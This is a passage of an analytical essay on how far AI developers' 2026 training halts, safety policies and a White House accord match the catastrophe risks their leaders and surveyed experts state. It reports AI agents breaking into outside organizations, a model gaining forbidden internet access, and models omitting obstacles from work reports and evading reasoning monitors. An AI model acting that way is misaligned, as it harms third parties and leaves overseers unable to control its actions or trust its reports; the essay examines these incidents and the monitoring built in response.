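People close to Anthropic disagree about how much it gave up. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider giving personal views points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, but accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A LessWrong commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy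 v3*, welcomes the new version's honesty but complains that Anthropic will now rely on arguments that merely seem reasonable to Anthropic.

On February 10, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research. So Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when it was getting closer to having to keep it. We would expect this timing from a company giving in to commercial pressure, but also from one that had thought seriously for the first time about what pausing alone would achieve.

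### The halts of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned training run for longer. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

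Anthropic stopped some work too. In July, it disclosed that its own models had breached three outside organizations during badly configured tests. In an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practice tasks.

On September 20, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, by its own account (ANI, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Later that month OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI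 Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

| When | Company | Trigger | What stopped | Length | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Attack on Hugging Face | Research use of frontier models that could run code or reach the internet | Varied by project | A limited version returned "fairly quickly", the rest case by case |
| Summer, announced August 18 | OpenAI | The attack, and signs that Astra might be at the Critical level | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Training resumed with stronger isolation and monitoring |
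| Until August 28 | OpenAI | The same | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Start date not given | The run began |
| August | OpenAI | Astra's possible Critical rating | Astra projects that did not meet new security rules | Varied by project | Safety and alignment projects moved to secure systems first |
| Summer, announced August 31 | Anthropic | Disclosed after its models breached outside organizations | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Not given |
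| September 20 | OpenAI | Unauthorized internet access by a research model | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | 11 days | Training resumed on October 1 without internet access |
| Late September | OpenAI | Poor results on staying within authorization | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanent | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17 |

### What made them stop

OpenAI wrote that these halts came at "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. When the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

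That rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. Harlan Stewart wants the same burden to apply to AI development as a whole, but no company has accepted that. OpenAI therefore seems to tolerate very little uncertainty about a specific suspicious act by one of its models, but much more about where the technology is heading.

All the halts in the table followed something a company had observed in its own models, rather than a change in anyone's general estimate of the odds of catastrophe. Anthropic announced no halt after Hubinger warned in September that the company still had no plan for aligning superintelligence, and Amodei's 25% estimate a year earlier had not led to one either.

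Astra's possible Critical rating is a partial exception, because OpenAI responded to evidence about what the model could do, as well as to what its agents had already done. On August 7 it added monitoring for all uses of Astra with tools, and it kept many Astra projects on hold until they met the stricter rules. So the capability threshold affected OpenAI's conduct before Astra itself had caused a known disaster. But this happened within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI gives both the attack and the possible rating as reasons for slowing down, so we can't tell whether the test results alone would have been enough.

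The halts were also short. The two training pauses with known lengths add up to 25 days. If safety work halved the risk of catastrophe every year, 25 days of it would cut a 25% risk to about 23.8%. Under Bostrom's formula, the best wait was nearly three years for the same starting risk and rate of progress. A short pause can be the right response to a security hole that takes two weeks to close, but it does almost nothing to solve the larger problem that Hubinger described.

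It may not even have solved the smaller one. Twenty-three days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, another of its models got past its restrictions. The company then went further and cut frontier training off from the live internet. It also built a control system that can stop a research project's model outputs within 35 seconds, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The system makes future halts easier, so OpenAI has less reason to avoid them.

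Outsiders can confirm only part of this. OpenAI resumed training on October 1 but didn't announce it until October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before the announcement, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research disclosed that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

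The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra looks like the clearest sacrifice, since OpenAI gave up a finished product. But its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, arrived less than two months later, and it isn't obvious how much safer it was. In OpenAI's own tests, quoted by Zvi, GPT-6.2 did about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work and, in some tests, better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. These results compare it with GPT-6, not the shelved model, so it could still be an improvement on GPT-6.1.

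Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or reached thresholds that mostly date from 2023. Anthropic loosened its policy at a similar point, but the changes OpenAI has announced so far tighten its rules by extending them further into training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on September 28, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a thorough argument from evidence of the kind that aviation and nuclear power require, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and doubts that AI can yet match those industries' rigor.

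By November, OpenAI required a model to pass a safety review before each new stage, from training to internal use to public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI also says it will respond to an "unacceptable safety risk", by slowing or stopping if necessary, and cites the summer pause as an example. But OpenAI decides which risks are unacceptable, and people dispute how well it has staffed this work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

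### The calls to slow down together

While the companies were halting parts of their own work, some people inside them asked for a slowdown that would bind everyone. In July, the employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" called for tools to slow automated AI development. In September, Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier" proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries.

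Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would do the same. Admitting evaluators was the easiest of the three steps, because they can work inside a company without slowing it down. Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and that each company could judge for itself when to wait. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

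The other companies have mostly done what Zuckerberg described. When OpenAI wrote in November that it was "pacing the development and release" of its models, it gave its training pause and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra as examples. Neither depended on an agreement with Anthropic or anyone else, and OpenAI could end either when it was satisfied with its own safeguards.

The US government hasn't supplied the missing agreement. Bessent had already ruled out a pause because of China. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation in favor of what Trump calls "tremendous self-policing". On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which now includes xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

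The accord is one page long and voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that the companies agreed to four layers of oversight:

- controls on models during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats and unintended access to computer systems
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor
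- an independent committee of the board to review the audits and make sure problems get fixed

These measures address the kind of failure that led to the summer's halts. They set no maximum risk or speed, and no level of danger at which a company would have to stop. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

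It's too early to know whether the companies will keep to the accord. On December 3, officials and the companies set the first deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They agreed only to "aim" to have the board committees meet by that January date.

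### What the halts say about the four readings

The halts count against the simplest version of the claim that the warnings are marketing, which is that executives don't take any of the danger seriously. A company that only wanted to look worried could have published an essay and continued its largest training run. But OpenAI's fear of another break-in is weak evidence about whether its leaders privately expect extinction, because even someone who dismissed that possibility would want to stop the company's software from attacking strangers.

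The pauses fit better with the view that leaders state general odds of doom without acting on them. They also fit the view that leaders do act on their estimates but blame the race, and so believe that one company's stopping would not lower the risk. A developer who cares only about the risk it adds would fix dangers its own models create, since nobody else can, and would carry on despite a large risk that it blames on the whole industry. The same conduct could therefore come from either kind of leader.

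The pauses weaken the race reading, though. OpenAI twice stopped much of its most advanced training unilaterally, and it didn't collapse. In November, Bloomberg reported that the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. This supports Irving's claim that companies overstate how trapped they are, at least for pauses of a few weeks. The pauses were too short to show what stopping for a year would do, or whether rivals would have slowed down as well.

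The halts complicate the criticism that continued building is a gamble with other people's lives, because they show that the companies will give up money and time to avoid some harms to outsiders. But they also help the critics, because they make it harder for executives to claim that stopping is impossible. A company that stops over an unauthorized connection to the internet also has to explain why a 10% chance of killing everyone isn't a stronger reason to stop.

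The companies' written limits and pauses provide the least evidence for or against the idea that the benefits justify the risk. Bostrom proposed moving fast and then pausing before releasing AGI, and developers haven't reached that point. OpenAI's willingness to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is mildly encouraging for anyone relying on such a pause. But GPT-6.1 was one update among many, and a company would give up far more by withholding the first AGI.

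### Liability, regulation and the stock market

Some explanations of the halts don't depend on leaders' views about catastrophe, and the strongest of these is legal liability. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and any that suffered losses might sue. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, is investigating several AI companies and is expected to demand documents and testimony from executives, according to Baker Botts. A White House task force is considering how existing liability law applies to AI.

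Liability explains the pattern in the table well. A company worried about lawsuits would stop for incidents with identifiable victims who could sue, but not for the risk of extinction, which would leave no one to sue. Liability explains less well why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra before the model had harmed any customers, though a model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and selling it could lead to lawsuits.

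Regulation may also have encouraged caution. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's Code of Practice. The European Commission's power to fine makers of general-purpose models was due to begin in August, the same month OpenAI announced its first training pause. The timing may be a coincidence, because the Hugging Face attack is enough to explain an August announcement. Companies hoping to avoid stricter laws would also want to show that they can police themselves.

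The effect of going public is harder to predict. A company about to sell shares has good reason to avoid another scandal, but also to release impressive products. Anthropic was days from its stock market debut in mid-November, while OpenAI had postponed its own listing until 2027, a delay Altman presented as a way to put safety first. If he meant it, OpenAI gave up more for safety by postponing the listing than by pausing training for 25 days. But OpenAI had just told more than 100 organizations about its agents' unauthorized activity, and might have struggled to sell shares on good terms anyway.

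## How the implied tolerance compares with what people say they would accept

The companies' safety frameworks set no maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe, so observers have to infer a leader's limit from the leader's actions. The alternative is to ask people what risk they would accept, as Fischhoff and his colleagues did about swimming, handguns and nuclear power in 1978. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, asked national security professionals the same question about AI.

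### Asking for the risk and the limit together

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 people, 87% of whom work or have worked for the US government. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and intelligence officials. Nearly all 111 had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy in their work.

In a survey of more than 70 questions, IST asked respondents how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. It also asked what level of catastrophic risk would be acceptable to society in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of AI leadership. According to the foreword, IST was looking for a "Compton Constant" for AI, named after Arthur Compton, who reportedly set a risk limit of three in a million for the atomic bomb.

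Forty percent of respondents put the risk itself at 5% or more, and 26% put it at 10% or more. Most of the lower answers were between 1% and 5%. Respondents thought extinction much less likely, and a majority put its probability below 1% over the next 50 years.

Their limits varied widely:

- 35% would accept only a risk below 1%.
- 26% would accept 5% or more, including 12% who would accept 20% or more.
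- 24% were too uncertain to name a limit.
- The remaining 15% or so presumably chose a limit between 1% and 5%.

IST then compared each person's estimate with their own limit. Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions. Of these, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 16% put it in the same range, and 39% put it in a lower one. The first two groups together make up IST's headline result, that 61% think the risk is at or above the level they call acceptable.

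People can put the risk above what they would accept without thinking it is especially high. For example, someone who would accept only a risk below 1% might put it at 3%, which is far below the odds that Hubinger or Amodei gives.

### How much the 61% shows

Of the 56 people, 25 put the risk above their limit, nine put it in the same range and 22 put it below. The 61% is therefore the 34 people who put the risk above their limit or in the same range, and they make up 31% of everyone who took the survey. The press release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), doesn't mention that the figure is based on only 56 people. Parts of the full report also claim that most respondents put the risk above their limit, but only 25 of the 56 did.

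How to count the nine people in between depends on what they were asked, which IST describes in two ways. In the text, IST says respondents gave the highest risk that society should accept. Someone who estimates the risk at 2% and would accept up to 4% would then give the same range for both answers, even though their estimate is within their limit. In a chart caption, IST says respondents gave the range of risk at which pursuing AI leadership would be unacceptable, which would put all nine over their limit.

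The 56 respondents weren't a random sample. IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and through people whom respondents suggested, and about two thirds of those invited didn't complete the survey. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably overrepresents people who see AI as an important issue and are interested in its risks. Such people might well give higher estimates and lower limits than their colleagues, and both would push up the 61%. Even a random sample of 56 would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, so the true share could be just under half.

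The Future of Life Institute, which funded the survey and was a partner in the project, campaigns on extreme risks from AI and published the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. IST says its authors alone are responsible for the analysis. The funding is a reason to prefer the detailed results to the headline, though not to think that anyone's answers are false.

The survey is also already a little out of date. It opened on April 30, just after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, and closed on July 15, just before the attack on Hugging Face became public. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes the lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who is sure that the summer's incidents would have changed the results. They would probably have raised people's estimates of the risk, but their effect on the limits is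 harder to guess, since a frightening event makes some people more cautious and gets others used to the danger.

Despite these faults, the survey has a large advantage over most arguments about AI leaders. Those arguments take a leader's estimate of the risk from an interview and infer his tolerance from his company's conduct, whereas IST asked each respondent for both, in questions about the same kind of event.

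IST's respondents also gave very different odds for different outcomes. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%. While 87% of them put that chance at 10% or higher, only 26% gave odds that high for a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people by 2050, even though that question covers a much longer period. Most of them evidently think people could lose control of AI without millions dying. A leader who counts loss of control in his p(doom) could therefore share these respondents' views and still quote a number several times higher than their odds of such a catastrophe.

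### What other groups believe

IST calls its survey the first of its kind. The other surveys described here measure what people believe or want, not the highest risk they would accept.

The research group AI Impacts ran one of these surveys in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

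In 2024, AI Impacts asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which covers the previous round, explains that each participant gets one of three versions of the question. One version asks only about catastrophes caused by people's inability to control AI, and another sets a limit of 100 years. Across all three versions, 51% of the 2024 respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

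Amodei's odds are high for an AI researcher but not unusual. The comparison is rough because the survey question covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, while Amodei didn't say what his number covers. AI Impacts also thinks researchers at frontier developers are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the venues it recruits from. A researcher can also give 10% odds without considering catastrophe their main worry. When University College London asked AI researchers for their main worry, only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk.

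A researcher who puts the odds of catastrophe at 10% might consider that risk acceptable in exchange for curing cancer, or might find it monstrous. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favored slowing or stopping frontier development. That suggests many of them think the present course is too risky, but they could want a slower pace for other reasons, and "slowing" could mean anything from a few extra weeks of testing to a ten-year delay.

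Researchers can also get large numbers by asking about smaller disasters. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But catastrophic outcomes included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and a bad enough cyberattack could cause losses that large without killing anyone. When the experts assumed practical precautions, the number of risks above 10% fell to five, so they evidently thought that much of the danger depends on what people do about it.

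Members of the public who chose to attend a talk about extinction gave even higher odds. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience when Soares presented the case from his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard University in March 2026. They used AI Impacts' question but told people to assume that AI companies would continue largely unimpeded. Of the roughly 180 people there, 89 answered both before and after the talk. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

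These numbers are weak evidence about the public as a whole, and Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk. After about an hour, a third of the audience had moved to a higher range. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine moved up and none moved down. Of the ten self-described experts, none moved up and two moved down. If estimates change this easily, a comparison between an estimate and a limit could give a different result a week later. IST's respondents know far more about AI than most of the public, so their answers may change less.

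In a more representative poll, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults in October 2025 how likely AI was to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% said somewhat or very likely. These answers are hard to convert into a probability, because one person might call a 20% chance "somewhat likely" and another might reserve the phrase for 60%.

Polls on the 2023 extinction statement are even less useful for comparing leaders with everyone else. Kestin and Soares report that 70% of American voters agreed with it in July 2023, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024 and 93% of the Harvard audience before the talk. But Amodei, Altman and Hassabis signed it too. People can agree that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority whether they would stop AI development at a 1% risk or only at 50%.

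### The leaders' figures beside the surveys

| Group or person | Question | Outcome | Period | Stated tolerance | Believed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security practitioners, 2026 | Probability and acceptable risk | More than 10 million deaths | Before 2050 | 35% accept only less than 1%; 26% accept 5% or more; 24% unsure | 40% give at least 5%; 26% give at least 10% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Probability | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None in the main version | Not asked | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
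| International AI experts, late 2025 | Probability, for each of 24 risks | For example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2025–2030 | Not asked | Over 10% for 18 of the 24 |
| American adults, October 2025 | How likely | AI destroys humanity | None given | Not asked | 53% say somewhat or very likely |
| Harvard audience, March 2026 | Probability if companies go ahead unimpeded | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None given | Not asked | Median in the 40–60% range before the talk, 60–80% after |
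| Hubinger, Anthropic | Own statement | All humans die | Ten years | Not in this statement | Over 10% |
| Amodei, Anthropic | p(doom) | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | Not asked | 25% |
| Musk, xAI | Own statement | AI "goes bad" | None given | Not in this statement | 10–20% |
| Altman, OpenAI | Interviews | Everybody dies | End of the decade, for the tolerance | Calls 10% unacceptable | "Very low", with no period |

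Most of these cells can't be compared because they cover different outcomes and periods. The closest match is between Hubinger's estimate and the limits in the IST survey. If everyone dies within ten years, more than 10 million people die before 2050. So anyone who accepts Hubinger's estimate must also put the risk that IST asked about at more than 10%, and possibly higher than his estimate, since many catastrophes would kill 10 million people without killing everyone.

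About 76% of IST's respondents named a limit. Roughly two thirds of those limits were below 5%, and 84% were below 20%, so a 10% risk would be too high for between 66% and 84% of the people who named one. By this group's standards, someone who shares Hubinger's estimate and thinks America should keep racing for AI leadership has an unusually high tolerance for risk. However, Hubinger doesn't run Anthropic, and his warning that the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence is not an endorsement of the race.

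Amodei's 25% would exceed at least 84% of the named limits if it referred only to mass death before 2050, but he didn't say that it did. For his risk of mass death before 2050 to be below 5%, more than four fifths of the 25% would have to cover other outcomes, such as lasting unemployment, dictatorship without mass killing, or disasters after 2050. At 10%, the bottom of his reported range, more than half would have to do so. His estimate probably exceeds most of the limits, but that conclusion requires some guessing. Musk's "goes bad" is at least as vague, so the same caution applies to his 10–20%.

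Altman came nearest to stating a limit when he rejected a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade and said the duty was the same at 6%. This is less strict than it sounds, because the end of the decade is only about four years away. If the risk totaled 6% by the end of 2030 and continued at the same yearly rate, it would pass 25% before 2050. Someone could reject Altman's 6% and still accept more risk by 2050 than nearly everyone in the IST survey would. Altman has rejected only a very dangerous path, and he says OpenAI isn't on one.

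Some people who don't run AI companies have named much lower limits, such as Aaronson's 2% for AI development as a whole and Russell's 1 in 100 million a year.

### Why the stated limits may be too low

IST's question about limits mentioned economic and strategic benefits but not medical ones. When the same respondents described in their own words what AI could do for humanity, more than half mentioned health, far more than named any other benefit. The omission could matter a lot, because in Jones's model with γ at 2, a planner who expects only faster growth accepts a 4.9% risk of extinction, while one who also expects lifespans to double accepts 29%. Some of the people who chose "below 1%" might have accepted a higher risk if the question had included another 50 years of healthy life among the benefits.

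The question also did not specify what would happen if America held back. A respondent who expected China to build the same systems regardless might accept a larger total risk, because stopping would prevent less of it. The phrase "AI leadership" does suggest a rival without naming one, and people who have spent a decade in national security probably value staying ahead of China more than most voters do, which would raise their limits.

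People also find small probabilities hard to handle. A 1% chance of exactly 10 million deaths is 100,000 expected deaths. Aaronson's 2% chance of extinction is 166 million expected deaths, far more than a certain catastrophe that killed 10 million. Anyone who agreed with Aaronson and judged purely by expected deaths would have no reason to stop at 1% on the IST question, unless they were imagining a catastrophe close to extinction. Some respondents may have been, since "more than 10 million" has no upper limit. Others may have picked a small-sounding percentage because the outcome was terrible.

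Respondents also didn't have to give up a product, a salary or a lead over China to say "below 1%", and IST paid them $150 for completing the survey whatever they answered. Altman didn't have to give anything up to answer either. It would be fairer to compare what leaders say with what respondents say, and on that comparison Altman doesn't sound very different from the respondents.

### Why the implied tolerances may be too high

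IST asked how much total risk society should accept. If a company is right that its rivals would keep building without it, it accepts only the risk it adds by continuing. Treating Amodei's 25% as his tolerance assumes that closing Anthropic would eliminate the whole risk.

If Anthropic added one percentage point to the chance of mass death before 2050, that increase would exceed about 46% of the limits that IST's respondents named, compared with at least 84% for a 25% risk. Even this comparison favors Anthropic, because the respondents' limits were for society as a whole, and a single developer would use up all of a 1% limit.

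Nanda finds a 10% chance of extinction absurdly high, yet he works at Google DeepMind. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, he would leave if he stopped believing that his work reduces the risk. His decision to stay depends on how he thinks his own work changes the risk rather than on the total risk, so his job doesn't imply that he finds 10% acceptable.

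Private rewards also raise the implied tolerance. A chief executive may think society should accept no more than a 1% risk, and still take more because he expects money, fame or a longer life from it. His conduct then reflects both his self-interest and his view of what society should accept, while most of IST's respondents had much less at stake when they named a limit. That doesn't excuse him, but the gap between his conduct and their answers could come partly from temptation, even if he would give the same answer as they did in a survey.

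### Respondents who are over their own limits

IST asked respondents how to balance speed against safety. Of all respondents, 38% chose "balanced", 29% leaned toward speed or strongly favored it, 20% leaned toward safety, and 12%, or about 13 people, would strongly prioritize safety. That is fewer than the 34 who think the risk is already at or above what they would accept. We might expect those 34 to want the race for AI leadership to stop, but IST didn't ask whether it should.

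IST doesn't report how the 34 answered this question. But only 13 people in total strongly prioritized safety, the strongest available answer against the present course, so at least 21 of the 34 chose something milder even though that course has reached or passed their limits. They may have leaned toward safety, or chosen "balanced" because they thought a balance would reduce the risk.

Some of the respondents' reasons probably resemble the companies'. A majority wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI weapons, but respondents rated international coordination the least effective safeguard on IST's list. Amodei similarly wants the industry to slow down together, but said in January that stopping is untenable. The respondents also work in or around a government that has decided, in the words of the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, that "the risks of not moving fast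 enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues).

Ordinary people also use AI despite fearing it. In the YouGov poll in which 53% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. SmarterArticles emphasizes that people read that AI might kill them and then ask a chatbot to draft an email. But one person's emails add practically nothing to the danger, so using a chatbot is poor evidence that someone accepts the risk. The companies' argument that stopping alone would achieve nothing is much more convincing from a customer than from Anthropic.

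IST's respondents agreed more about particular uses of AI than about probabilities. About 96% said that only people should decide to use nuclear weapons, and 70% would bar AI from starting military actions that could lead to war between states. Tkeshelashvili and her colleagues suggest that deciding which actions to forbid, whatever the odds, may be more urgent than agreeing on an acceptable risk. The companies show a similar preference for things that people can describe and test when they set capability thresholds.

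The respondents and the companies differ more over what to build. IST asked respondents which kind of AI system they thought developers should prioritize, with four options that combined high or low autonomy with a general or narrow purpose. Only 10% chose highly autonomous, general-purpose systems, the kind that frontier developers are competing to build.
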